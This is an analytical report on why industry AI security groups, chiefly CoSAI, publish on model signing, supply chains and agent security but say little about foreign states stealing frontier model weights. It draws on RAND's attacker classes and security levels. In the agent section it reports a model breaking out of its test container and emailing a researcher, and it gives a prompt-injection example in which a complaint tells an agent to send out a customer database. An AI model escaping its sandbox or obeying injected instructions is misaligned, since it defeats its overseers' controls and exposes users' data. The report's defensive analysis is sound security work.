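# Why industry AI security consortia concentrate on supply chains and applications and say little about state theft of model weights

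## Model weights, state attackers and industry coalitions

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. A stored large language model is mostly a file of these numbers, plus a comparatively short description (the architecture) of how a computer should combine them with a user's input. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well, so they are the product of the data, computing time and engineering that the developer paid for. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without its developer.

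Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have joined other technology firms in several groups that share security practices. The most prominent is the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). These groups have written a lot about software supply chains and AI applications, but little about how to stop a foreign state from copying a frontier model's weights.

### Why a state would want the weights

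Training a model costs far more than running one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the non-profit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The figures are old, but the gap matters because a thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, which the RAND team thinks an attacker might infer from the structure of the weights.

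A state has reasons to steal model weights besides saving money. A developer can monitor what its customers ask, refuse some requests and close accounts, but it has no such control over a copy on someone else's machines. An intelligence service could therefore use a stolen model for tasks the developer would block, without anyone outside knowing. AI companies also say their technology could dominate future warfare and shift the balance of power between countries. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that OpenAI has used training sessions to warn its staff about approaches by state-sponsored actors, and that employees at Anthropic and Google have heard similar warnings.

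Despite the warnings, there is little public evidence that a state has stolen frontier weights. In October 2026 US authorities arrested an OpenAI employee over a listening device behind a television in a company conference room. His lawyer says that the only charge is under a federal recording statute and that there is no allegation of trade-secret theft or of work for a foreign government. Nevo and colleagues count one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently, both times onto the open internet. The lack of a known state theft is only weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts whom the RAND team interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

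Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights. People often confuse it with tampering, in which an attacker alters a model file before someone else loads it, perhaps to plant a hidden behaviour, and so harms the recipient. The standard remedy for tampering is model signing, in which the publisher attaches a cryptographic signature to the files so that a recipient can detect any change and check who signed. Signing is part of a wider effort to establish provenance, a verifiable record of who made a model or program, how, and from what. Signing does not protect against theft, since a stolen copy of a signed model still carries a valid signature.

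The other is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Developers call it adversarial when a rival does it at scale and against the provider's terms. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber-defence agency CISA had accused China-based companies of doing this to American models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) counts six firms and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. The attacker poses as a customer and ends up with an imitation of the model, without breaking in or taking the weights, so the main defence is spotting suspicious accounts. A developer could therefore be very good at catching distillation and still protect its weights badly.

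### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 study supplies most of the vocabulary for this subject. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, among them 14 staff members of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and compiled the routes by which an attacker could get at a developer's weights. RAND lists 38 such attack vectors in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
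- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the primary security system altogether
- AI-specific attack vectors
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access to systems
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence

The study covers mimicking a model as well as copying it, so it lists distillation among the AI-specific vectors. It includes most entries because there is evidence that they have been used successfully in the real world, and a few because several experts vouched for attacks that are not publicly known.

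The study then sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and matches each class with a security level (SL1 to SL5).

| Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
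| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with sensitive access | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people of varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
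| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their few highest priorities | SL5 |

SL1 to SL3 are therefore meant to stop amateurs, criminals and insiders, and SL4 and SL5 to stop states. The boundary is a little blurred at SL3, because a state may recruit an insider, and the study rates bribery as likely to succeed even for a criminal syndicate. The definitions are also more cautious at the higher levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading cyber powers, which the strongest countries can mount more than 100 times a year. For SL5, the study claims only that one could plausibly say the system would thwart most top-priority operations.

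The experts also estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector. For "candidate placement", in which the attacker gets an agent hired by the target company, they put the chance at 20 per cent at most for every class up to and including criminal syndicates, 40 to 60 per cent for an ordinary state operation, and more than 80 per cent for a top-priority one. The example in RAND's (2024) press release, finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, shows a similar spread from amateurs to top state operations. It separates states from criminals less well, because criminal syndicates have a 60 to 80 per cent chance in the full table.

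These scores assume the victim is an average technology company with SL1 defences, which a frontier developer presumably exceeds. "Success" means a step that brings the attacker closer to the weights, and a complete theft may take several such steps. The scores are rounded estimates of where expert opinion centred, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. The study is also inconsistent about how many vectors only states can use, with about a dozen in its summary, eight in its main text and nine if counted from the scores in its table.

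For each level, the study proposes a benchmark set of security measures. SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. SL3 restricts who and what can access the weights and adds an insider-threat programme. SL4 removes reliance on ordinary software at critical points and requires hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when they are used to serve customers. The required number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, that some of the missing measures might take around five years to develop and deploy, and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach that level.

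RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND therefore presents the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

### What a consortium can and cannot do

Here, a consortium means a group of competing firms that jointly writes guidance, tools or standards. It has no power over outsiders and usually little over its own members, whereas a regulator can order a company to protect its weights and punish it for failing to.

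Formal standards bodies fall somewhere between the two. They follow set procedures and invite comment from non-members. In August 2025, for example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published a concept paper on security controls for AI systems and opened it to comment, and it went on to collect reactions to more detailed outlines into 2026. Organisations can adopt as many or as few of NIST's suggestions as suit them, so such a body differs from a consortium less in legal force than in who sets the agenda. NIST answers to a government and to public comment, whereas a consortium's members supply the staff time, choose the subjects and decide what to release, and an outsider who thinks the members have missed something important can only complain.

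Firms have practical reasons to work through consortia. Some security tools, such as signature formats, are of little use unless many companies adopt the same one. Joint work spreads the cost of guidance that no member could sell on its own, and it tends to move faster than a formal standards process. It also gives members early influence over practices that large customers or regulators may later demand, and some public credit for taking security seriously.

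### The observation, and four ways to explain it

CoSAI's publications mostly concern model signing, risk governance and the security of AI agents (models that act through tools, for example by running code or calling other services). This work is relevant to weight theft, though it covers RAND's list of attack vectors unevenly. Two of the three vectors in RAND's supply-chain category, compromised services or equipment and compromised code, give a criminal syndicate a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success and a state more than 80. The SL4 benchmark also requires all software to meet level 3 of SLSA, an industry-written specification for software supply chains. Good supply-chain guidance therefore closes some of the routes to the weights. The gap that needs explaining is in guidance on how to store and isolate the weights, whom to let near them, how to deal with planted or bribed staff, and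 how to test these defences against an opponent with a government's resources.

Members' incentives are the most obvious candidate explanation. Companies write about what they sell and what their customers ask for. A bank that buys an AI agent wants to know that the agent will not leak its records, and a hospital that downloads a model wants to know that the files are genuine. Neither has much reason to ask how the developer guards its own copy of the weights. Strong protection also burdens developers in ways that customers never see, since the SL4 and SL5 measures that most divided RAND's experts were the ones that would slow research and collaboration. If incentives explain the pattern, the guidance should track products and customer demand regardless of how technically difficult a subject is, and it should begin to cover weight protection once an important buyer requires it.

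A second possibility is that the subject is too sensitive to discuss publicly. A detailed account of how developers defend their weights would help people steal them, and Nevo and colleagues accept that companies hold security information that they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally". If this explanation is right, consortia would say little in public but do real work in private, through closed working groups or confidential exchanges of threat information. Nobody else, including think tanks and governments, would publish detailed guidance either, because it would do the same damage. RAND's public benchmarks count against this explanation, though how much depends on whether such lists contain the details that would help an attacker.

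Alternatively, the firms may see state theft of model weights as a problem for governments, which traditionally counter foreign intelligence services and have classified knowledge of what those services can do. On this view, it is sensible for industry to handle ordinary security and leave state attackers to governments. RAND's remark about needing help from the national security community gives this view some support. If the explanation is right, the consortia's documents should explicitly assign the task to governments, and governments should be doing it. If the documents assign the task but no government has taken it on, they would show only that the firms had found a reason to leave it alone.

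Finally, consortia may have no established practice to write down. They are good at recording what several members already do, but if no developer has built an SL4 or SL5 system, they have nothing tested to record. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* carried the story, noting that Reuters could not verify it. If lack of practice explains the silence, consortia would be silent mainly about the levels no developer has reached and would give reasonably full guidance on the levels below.

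More than one of these explanations could be true, and all four are consistent with silence about SL5. The lower security levels help distinguish them. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL2 requires, and according to the study, developers could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and setting up a programme against insider threats. These measures are already public, and firms are well able to carry them out themselves. If consortia have published little even about these measures, then secrecy, missing practice and deference to governments are all weak explanations at that level, and members' incentives become the most likely one.

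## The Coalition for Secure AI: its charter against its publications

Fourteen companies announced CoSAI in July 2024 at the Aspen Security Forum, an annual national security conference. CoSAI is a project of OASIS Open, a standards body that supplies its procedures and licences. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the founders, so the group has always included companies whose model weights a foreign state would want.

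### What the charter covers

The CoSAI charter gives the project a scope that is "broad by design", covering the secure building, integration, deployment and operation of AI systems. Its list of example risks begins with "stealing the model" and goes on to include data poisoning (planting bad examples in training data), prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) and several ways of extracting private data from a trained model. The OASIS (2024) press release launching the project also lists model theft first. The charter excludes content safety, meaning misinformation, hateful content, bias, and the use of models to write malware or phishing messages. Since weight theft is within the charter's scope, the gap is in what the members went on to write.

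Other parts of the charter make the later output less surprising. The founders promised guidance and tools for developers "regardless of their experience or budget". Most such developers build on somebody else's model, so they have no frontier weights to guard, and guidance written for all of them will tend to skip a problem that only a few very large companies have. The founders also promised not to duplicate the work of other organisations, and named the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, along with four bodies with wider remits. They could reasonably have expected the Forum to deal with frontier weights.

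The charter also limits the project to security risks "specific to AI systems". Many of the measures that protect weights, such as vetting staff, separating networks and guarding the building, would protect any valuable secret. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) applies the same limit, leaving general incident response to existing guidance such as NIST's. The limit would justify not writing a general manual on keeping secrets, but it is a weaker reason to leave out the problems peculiar to models. Researchers need to experiment on the weights every day, and a company that sells access to a model has to load the weights onto many machines that answer requests from outside.

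### Who pays and who votes

Sponsors fund CoSAI, and any developer can take part in its technical work for free. According to CoSAI's description of its governance, each sponsor appoints one voting member of the Project Governing Board, which sets strategy and budget, creates workstreams and approves official publications. A Technical Steering Committee, whose seats go to sponsors and some academic, non-profit and government members, oversees the technical work and has one representative on the board.

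The premier sponsors in 2024 were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal. OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) lists ten. Intel is no longer among them, and the additions are the consulting firm EY and four security vendors (Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler). CoSAI announced Meta as a premier sponsor in February 2026, and its *Addressing what's next in securing enterprise AI* reports more than 45 partner organisations in total.

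Only a few of the coalition's partners train frontier models. If Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all count, and if every partner holds a vote, frontier developers have about six votes in 45. The rest mostly sell security tools, computing or consulting to companies that use AI, or use it themselves. The founders' launch statements had a similar emphasis. Amazon wrote about the confidentiality of customer data, PayPal about safe transactions, and Cohere about encouraging wider adoption. None of the fourteen mentioned the theft of models. Launch statements are publicity and poor evidence of companies' private concerns, but they suggest what sponsors thought their customers wanted to hear.

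The papers' contributors come from much the same mix of companies. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) lists thirteen editors and contributors, three of whom work for Thomson Reuters, a publisher of legal and business information. Others come from Google, NVIDIA, IBM, Dell and several security companies. None works for OpenAI or Anthropic, although Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic appears in the acknowledgements as co-chair of the steering committee.

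CoSAI still had access to expertise on weight protection. Besides Srinivasan, it could call on Jason Clinton, who was Anthropic's chief information security officer when the project launched, so his job included guarding the company's weights. In 2026 he co-presented CoSAI's work at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event, on how to connect AI agents safely to other software. The count of six votes in 45 is also not evidence that a majority ever refused to take up weight theft. A frontier developer could have proposed a workstream on it, and the only observable fact is that the board has not created one.

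CoSAI does most of its work in public repositories under open licences. This suits shared tools but makes CoSAI an awkward place to compare defences against an intelligence service. Members may well discuss the subject somewhere more private, and CoSAI's silence is not evidence of whether they do.

### Four workstreams, and a policy that never appeared

CoSAI divides its work into four streams:

- Software supply chain security for AI systems extends SLSA, the specification for software supply chains that RAND requires at SL4, to AI models. The aim is to record who trained a model, how, and whether anyone has altered it since.
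- Preparing defenders for a changing cybersecurity landscape gives security teams advice on investments and countermeasures as AI changes both attack and defence.
- AI security risk governance produces a catalogue of risks and controls, with checklists for organisations that build or use AI products.
- Secure design patterns for agentic systems deals with AI agents.

The charter had only the first three streams, and the board later added a fourth on agents. CoSAI (2026), a review of the project's second year, lists eight working groups inside the streams. Three are specifically about agents, covering their development lifecycle, their credentials, and agents that handle images and sound as well as text. The other five cover zero-trust design, telemetry (the collection of data on how systems behave), the catalogue of risks, AI-written code, and shared responsibility and compliance.

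The defenders' workstream has also moved towards ordinary businesses. It was founded to identify the investments needed to counter "the offensive cybersecurity capabilities of current and potential AI models", which is a frontier AI problem. On GitHub, CoSAI now describes the workstream's subject as the security impact of AI use by business applications, attackers and defenders.

The governance stream came closest to addressing the security of frontier model weights. Its proposed deliverables included "responsible scaling policies", recommendations for executive risk committees and a rubric for deciding whether an organisation is ready to launch an AI system. A responsible scaling policy, a term Anthropic popularised, is a developer's public commitment to adopt stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, usually including protection of the weights. A shared template from CoSAI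 would have been a natural place for guidance on weight theft.

No such document has appeared. In June 2026 CoSAI still listed it as a proposal, the second-year review in July did not include one, and CoSAI's announcements up to early October 2026 do not mention one. The stream has instead produced the catalogue of risks and a framework for dividing responsibility between suppliers and users of AI. The proposed document might not have covered weights. It appears in the list of proposals beside a rubric for "secure AI integration and use", so CoSAI may have meant it as a policy for companies that adopt AI.

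### What CoSAI has published

In its charter, CoSAI promised a survey of each founding workstream's field by the end of 2024. The supply chain survey, *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), came out in June, and *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems, V 1.0* (2025) followed in July. The signing and incident response papers came out that autumn. Since January 2026 most of the papers have been about agents, beginning with a guide to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. CoSAI's news page lists three more papers from September and October 2026. CoSAI has also published design principles for agents and taken over Project CodeGuard, a set of Cisco material on securing AI-written code.

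The Risk Map is CoSAI's catalogue of threats and controls. It draws on the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), a guide to securing AI systems that Google published for the industry and later donated to CoSAI. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* covers fifteen risks, including "Model Exfiltration".

| Publication | Asset protected | Attacker assumed | Intended reader | On stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain risks and controls, June 2025 | Data, models, applications, infrastructure | Data poisoners, insiders who alter models, attackers who get into software libraries | Executives, security staff, AI engineers | Threat tables list altered weights and have no entry for copied ones; text asks for tight control of access to models |
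| Preparing Defenders, July 2025 | A company's AI systems, data and intellectual property | Prompt injectors, data extractors, poisoners | Security staff and leaders in companies that use AI | Covers copying a model through mass queries |
| Signing ML Artifacts, September 2025 | Integrity and origin of model files | Anyone who alters a model, including an insider or a model hub | Producers and recipients of models | Claims that signing helps to detect unauthorised distribution |
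| Incident response, October 2025 | AI systems in use | Poisoners, prompt injectors, thieves of cloud credentials | Security leaders, engineers, incident responders, compliance staff | Defines model theft as stealing weights, then gives an example of imitation |
| MCP security, January 2026; version 2, September 2026 | Links between agents and tools | Attackers who abuse an agent's identity or delegated authority | Organisations that deploy agents | Not mentioned in CoSAI's summaries |
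| Future of Agentic Security, March 2026 | Groups of agents working in companies | Not set out in the summary | Companies that use agents | Not mentioned in the summary |
| Agentic identity and access, April 2026 | Whatever an agent can reach | Anyone acting through an agent's permissions | Companies that use agents | Not mentioned in the summary |
| Shared responsibility framework, May 2026 | Accountability when an AI system fails | None in particular | Model and cloud providers, application teams | Not mentioned in the summary |
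| Zero Trust for AI Systems, September 2026 | Systems around a model | The AI system itself, as an insider | Security teams | Not mentioned in the summary |
| Artifact Integrity Maturity Model, October 2026 | Integrity and origin of model files | Suppliers of unsigned or altered models | Teams that put outside models into use | Not mentioned in the summary |
| Risk Map, updated continuously | Data, infrastructure, model, application | Varies by risk | Seven roles, from model provider to application developer | Almost certainly lists theft, which it would inherit from SAIF |

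These documents do mention theft, though usually briefly. CoSAI's incident response framework, for example, defines "Model Theft/Extraction" as the unauthorised duplication or stealing of weights and architecture, which accurately describes weight theft. But its illustration is someone reverse engineering a chatbot to replicate its behaviour, which is imitation rather than theft of the weights.

The framework's summary then gives "Model/Data Exfiltration or Leakage" as an example of a playbook, a prepared set of steps for one kind of incident. None of the six sample playbooks has that name. Five are about poisoned training data or malicious text that reaches a model through its inputs, memory or reference documents. The other covers attackers who trick a cloud server into handing over its access credentials, and includes a case study of the data breach at the bank Capital One. It is the most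 useful of the six to a frontier developer, because stolen cloud credentials could also give access to the storage that holds the model weights.

In *Preparing Defenders*, CoSAI advises security teams to log unauthorised queries and scraping of a model's interface, and suggests that the teams who test defences try to copy a model through such queries. Both measures address imitation, which suits CoSAI's intended readers, because a model that a company offers through an interface can be imitated whether or not the company holds the weights.

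Google's SAIF has the best description of weight theft in the CoSAI family. It covers theft by intruders who break into a cloud environment, by insiders, and by outsiders who have taken over privileged insider accounts. Its real-world example is the leak of Meta's Llama model. SAIF also distinguishes theft from imitation, which it calls "Model Reverse Engineering", and so does not confuse the two as the incident response framework does.

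To prevent theft, Google recommends keeping an inventory of models and data, controlling access to them, and using tools with secure default settings. RAND's lower levels rely on similar measures, but Google does not grade them by the strength of the attacker. Google also notes that a stored model is modest in size, so its size does little to hinder a thief. RAND's SL4 limits outgoing data, which makes size an obstacle. Guidance on defending against states would have to include such limits, but SAIF does not.

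The Risk Map uses SAIF's names for many of its controls, including "Secure-by-Default ML Tooling" and "Input Validation and Sanitization", so it very probably took the theft entry from SAIF as well. CoSAI presents the map as a correction to an "overemphasis on model-centric threats". CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* also says that AI security is not just about protecting models. This is good advice for most organisations. A bank is far more likely to lose money through a badly configured agent than through the theft of a model it rents. A frontier developer is in a different position because its model is the most valuable thing it owns.

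At the lowest security levels, CoSAI's papers do address theft, with a line or two each on encrypting saved copies of a model during training, keeping an inventory, and limiting access to stored models. CoSAI devoted many pages to tampering at a similar level of difficulty, so neither secrecy nor a lack of established practice explains well why theft got so little space.

### How model signing works

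Signing is the consortium's most developed technical subject. CoSAI recommends an existing method, the Model Signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

First, the producer hashes the model's files, which turns each into a short fingerprint called a digest. Changing a single bit of a file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same digest. A small model may need only one digest. For larger models, CoSAI recommends a separate digest for each file, so that the computer can hash several files at once and a recipient can check only the ones it will use. For the very largest models, the producer can hash portions of each file.

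Next, the producer lists the digests in a manifest. A model usually consists of several files (weights, configuration, and the tokeniser that splits text into tokens), and one manifest covers them all, so recipients don't have to match a separate signature to each file. The producer puts the manifest into a standard form so that the same content always gives the same bytes.

The producer then signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A thief who steals a long-lived private key can sign malicious files in the producer's name, so many projects now use Sigstore, an open-source signing service that ties each signature to an identity with a short-lived certificate. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, users can still check the signature after the certificate has expired. The signature is stored in a separate file, so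 it works with any model format.

Finally, the recipient verifies. It decides whether it trusts the identity behind the signature, checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on its own disk, and compares the results with the list. In symbols, the producer of files $f_1, \dots, f_n$ computes $h_i = H(f_i)$ for each file, collects the digests in a manifest $M$, and publishes the signature $\sigma$ on $M$. A recipient with files $f'_1, \dots, f'_n$ accepts the model only if $\sigma$ is valid for $M$ and

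$$H(f'_i) = h_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

An insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, so CoSAI wants producers to sign it as early as possible and again on publishing. Recipients should verify the signature straight after downloading the model and ideally again just before loading it. OpenSSF adds that model hubs, the websites that distribute models, should check the signature when someone uploads a model, and that anyone using a model as the starting point for another should check it too.

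A valid signature on the manifest shows that the signer approved the files, but not that the signer made them carefully. Google (2023) made this point when it proposed combining signatures with SLSA, which adds a record of how the producer built the model. CoSAI sorts signed statements about a model, called attestations, into three kinds. An integrity claim ties a model to a digest, a provenance claim records the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim states another fact, such as a test score. If a developer trains a model with a software library that an attacker has corrupted and then signs the result, the signature will still be valid. But if a provenance claim lists the library's version, customers can find out that their model was affected once the corruption is discovered.

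CoSAI defines three maturity levels for model signing: signatures on single models, then linked signatures that trace a model back to those it came from, then structured records that software can check against an organisation's rules. These levels look a little like RAND's security levels, but they measure how much a recipient can find out about a model, whereas RAND's measure which attackers a developer can keep out. An organisation could reach CoSAI's highest level while protecting its weights only to SL1.

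### A stolen copy of a signed model

Suppose a developer's model consists of four weight files, a configuration file and a tokeniser. The developer has signed its six-line manifest.

An attacker who wants to harm the model's users changes some numbers in the third weight file and uploads the altered model to a hub. A user downloads it, hashes the six files, and rejects the model because the third file's digest doesn't match the signed manifest. The attacker could sign a new manifest, but only under a different name. Google cites PoisonGPT as an example of the kind of attack that signing would expose. In that 2023 demonstration, researchers planted a false fact in an open model and uploaded it under a name very close to the original publisher's. If models were signed, such a model would either fail the check or be traceable to its signer.

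A second attacker steals the model by copying all six files from the developer's storage. The copies are identical to the originals, so $f'_i = f_i$ for every file and all six digests match. If the thief also took the signature, verification succeeds on the thief's machine as it would on a customer's. The model also runs without the signature, because the calculation doesn't use it. Verification doesn't alert the developer to the theft either, since the developer's own files are unchanged and still verify.

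Signing helps a little if a stolen model becomes public, because the developer could compare the leaked files with its manifest and show that they are its own. But changing one number in each weight file would break the match, and a state that keeps the model to itself leaves the developer nothing to compare.

CoSAI nevertheless lists "Intellectual Property (IP) Protection" among the benefits of model signing, and claims that signing helps producers detect unauthorised distribution. Its explanation covers only a narrower case, in which producer B signs all its models so that nobody else can release a model and pass it off as B's. That protects B's reputation, but a thief would have no reason to attribute a stolen model to B.

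How much a developer gains from signing therefore depends on how it distributes its models. NVIDIA has signed every model in its public catalogue since March 2025, and anyone who downloads one can check its signature. Customers of a closed frontier model never receive its files, so they have nothing to verify. The developer of a closed model can still use signing internally, for instance to confirm that the model on its servers is the one it trained.

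Signing could also become part of a defence against theft if combined with encryption. In a technique called confidential computing, a developer encrypts its stored weights and uses processors that release the decryption key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software. Signatures are a good way to mark that software as approved. The signing paper mentions confidential computing near the end as a direction for future work.

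### Agents and what they can reach

Agent identity controls also limit the damage from one kind of attack. Suppose a company uses an agent to answer customer complaints, and one complaint contains hidden instructions to send the customer database to an outside address. The model may well follow them. If it does, and the agent has an employee's full permissions, the attacker gets the database. Giving the agent its own identity, with access only to the current complaint and only until it has dealt with it, limits the loss to that complaint.

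The difficulty grows when agents pass work to each other. CoSAI reports that most questions about its first MCP guide concerned identity and delegation, such as what happens when an agent acts on a user's behalf through five steps instead of one. By the last step, it may be hard to tell whose authority the agent is using. The September 2026 paper on zero trust (an approach that grants no user or program access just for being inside the network) is based on the idea that access decisions must be made outside the model, where hidden instructions cannot influence them.

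For most companies none of this concerns weights. Frontier developers are an exception because they use agents for their own research and engineering, and some of those agents may work close to the weights. An outsider who hijacked such an agent would have an insider's access. The agent might also exceed its limits on its own. CoSAI argues for sandboxing, or running an agent inside a sealed environment, by citing an incident from the documentation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The model broke out of its container during a test, and the researcher found out when it emailed him. CoSAI now advises readers to treat an agent as a possible insider threat, and a developer that followed this advice would close a route to its weights.

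In its supply-chain paper, CoSAI recommends restricting a model's functions to read-only operations where possible, which stops a hijacked agent from deleting or altering records. This does not prevent weight theft, because a thief only needs to read the weights. The paper's other recommendation, least privilege (giving each program the minimum access it needs), is the relevant one here.

### Two meanings of "supply chain"

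People in AI security use "supply chain" for two things, and CoSAI's supply-chain paper covers both. One is customer assurance, the evidence a customer has about a model or application that a developer supplies. The other is supplier compromise, in which an attacker gets into a developer's systems through the software, equipment or services the developer buys.

Most of CoSAI's advice on signing and provenance serves customer assurance, as does its long section on hosted models. That section lists the evidence a customer should request from a provider, including proof that the infrastructure matches its declared configuration, scans of software components for known flaws, access logs, and assessments by outside auditors.

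Supplier compromise is the meaning of "supply chain" that matters for weight theft. Training code usually draws on many open-source libraries, which in turn depend on others that the engineers may never have heard of. An attacker who slips malicious code into one of these libraries can run it inside the training system with the training job's permissions, which must include reading and writing the weights. The attacker can then alter the weights or, if the network allows it, send them out.

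CoSAI describes the attack well but mostly considers tampering with the model rather than theft of its weights. In its tables for training, a vulnerable library lets an adversary manipulate the model's behaviour, and a malicious insider with access to storage changes the weights. CoSAI's remedies for the insider are access controls and signatures, but only the access controls would also hinder an insider who wanted a copy. Elsewhere in the paper, CoSAI asks for thorough logging of all write operations in the development infrastructure. Copying is a read operation, so a developer that logged only writes would have no record of a theft. CoSAI also asks for audit logs of access to models, and a developer that followed both recommendations would have a record of copying as well as changes.

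The defences against a corrupted library are the same whatever the attacker wants. CoSAI recommends that developers pin every library to an exact version, check its digest, scan it for known flaws, keep a list of all components, and have a second person review changes to the source code. These measures make it harder to get malicious code into a frontier developer's systems, and they resemble RAND's recommendations.

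Work on customer assurance also helps protect model weights, because frontier developers are themselves software customers. When the maintainers of a popular library publish signed provenance records so that banks can trust it, OpenAI and Anthropic can check the same records before they use the library in training. The maintainers produce the records once, and everyone downstream benefits. CoSAI's effort to spread SLSA therefore does more for weight security than its choice of examples would suggest.

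This help is limited because supply-chain attacks are only one of RAND's nine categories, and provenance records do nothing to stop a bribed engineer, a foreign spy on the staff, or an intruder with stolen credentials. Customer assurance might help indirectly against some of these threats. If large customers insisted on access logs and outside audits, as CoSAI recommends, a provider would have to build controls that also protect its weights, and an auditor might notice if they were weak. But CoSAI advises customers to ask for this evidence to find out whether their data is safe and whether someone has altered the model, not whether someone has copied it.

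## Other industry bodies compared

Frontier developers are a small minority in CoSAI, which may be why its papers mostly serve companies that use AI. Other industry bodies offer a rough check on this explanation. If members' interests determine what a body publishes, one made up only of frontier developers should cover weight theft much more than CoSAI does, and one made up of application builders should cover it less.

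### The Frontier Model Forum's public guidance

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious test case because all its members train large models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and it still has only those six members. It is a non-profit that the companies support, and it has a policy against lobbying. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell other developers' models through their clouds, so they store other companies' weights as well as their own.

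The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Security Workstream* describes frontier systems as "high-value targets for adversaries and threat actors" and defines the group's job as working out how to secure the places where developers train and run them. This job is closer to weight protection than the remit of any of CoSAI's four workstreams.

The Frontier Model Forum's main publication on the subject is *Foundational Security Practices*, an issue brief from July 2024. Its first paragraph mentions the theft of frontier models. The Forum recommends controlling access to the weights and encrypting them both in storage, including backups, and whenever they cross a network. Several of its other recommendations would also protect weights. It recommends "quorum-based" approval for security-critical tasks, which requires at least two privileged administrators to cooperate. It also recommends a programme against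 insider threats, in which the company monitors staff activity on its systems, keeps accurate records of who can access what, and trains employees to look out for problems among colleagues.

Suppose an engineer has taken a bribe to copy a model. Encryption stops him from reading a stolen backup disk, but a computer must decrypt the weights to run the model, so he can look for a program that already has permission to decrypt them. The quorum rule would hinder him if the company counted reading the weights as a security-critical task, and monitoring might catch him trying. A frontier developer would find this brief more useful than any of CoSAI's papers.

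By RAND's standards, the brief covers much of SL2 and parts of SL3. It does not specify how many independent security layers companies need or limit how fast data may leave the systems that hold the weights, and it does not mention states or intelligence services as attackers. It also recommends that companies keep good backups so that they can recover a lost model quickly, but does not discuss how this fits with RAND's advice to keep fewer copies. However, the Forum meant the brief as a baseline and promised a series with more detail on practices "unique to frontier model security". In a progress update that August, it reported that it had begun bringing together security experts from its member firms and hoped to publish more.

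The next briefs on protecting models came in 2026, one on distillation in February and one on AI agents in June. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to the end of July 2026, has 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. None has "weights" or "theft" in its title, and five of the briefs are about biological risks. Titles are a crude guide, since a report on safety frameworks may well touch on security. But the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) has the same emphasis. The achievements it highlights are work on safety frameworks, more than $10 million in research funding, and an agreement to share information.

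Membership therefore seems to have made some difference. About a year after its founding, the Forum published basic guidance on protecting weights, including from insiders, while CoSAI has offered a line or two in papers on other subjects. The Forum then turned to agents, as CoSAI did, and has published nothing comparable on the stronger defences needed against a state attacker.

### What the members tell each other

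The Forum also has a private channel. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement which, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts at "unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models"
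- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

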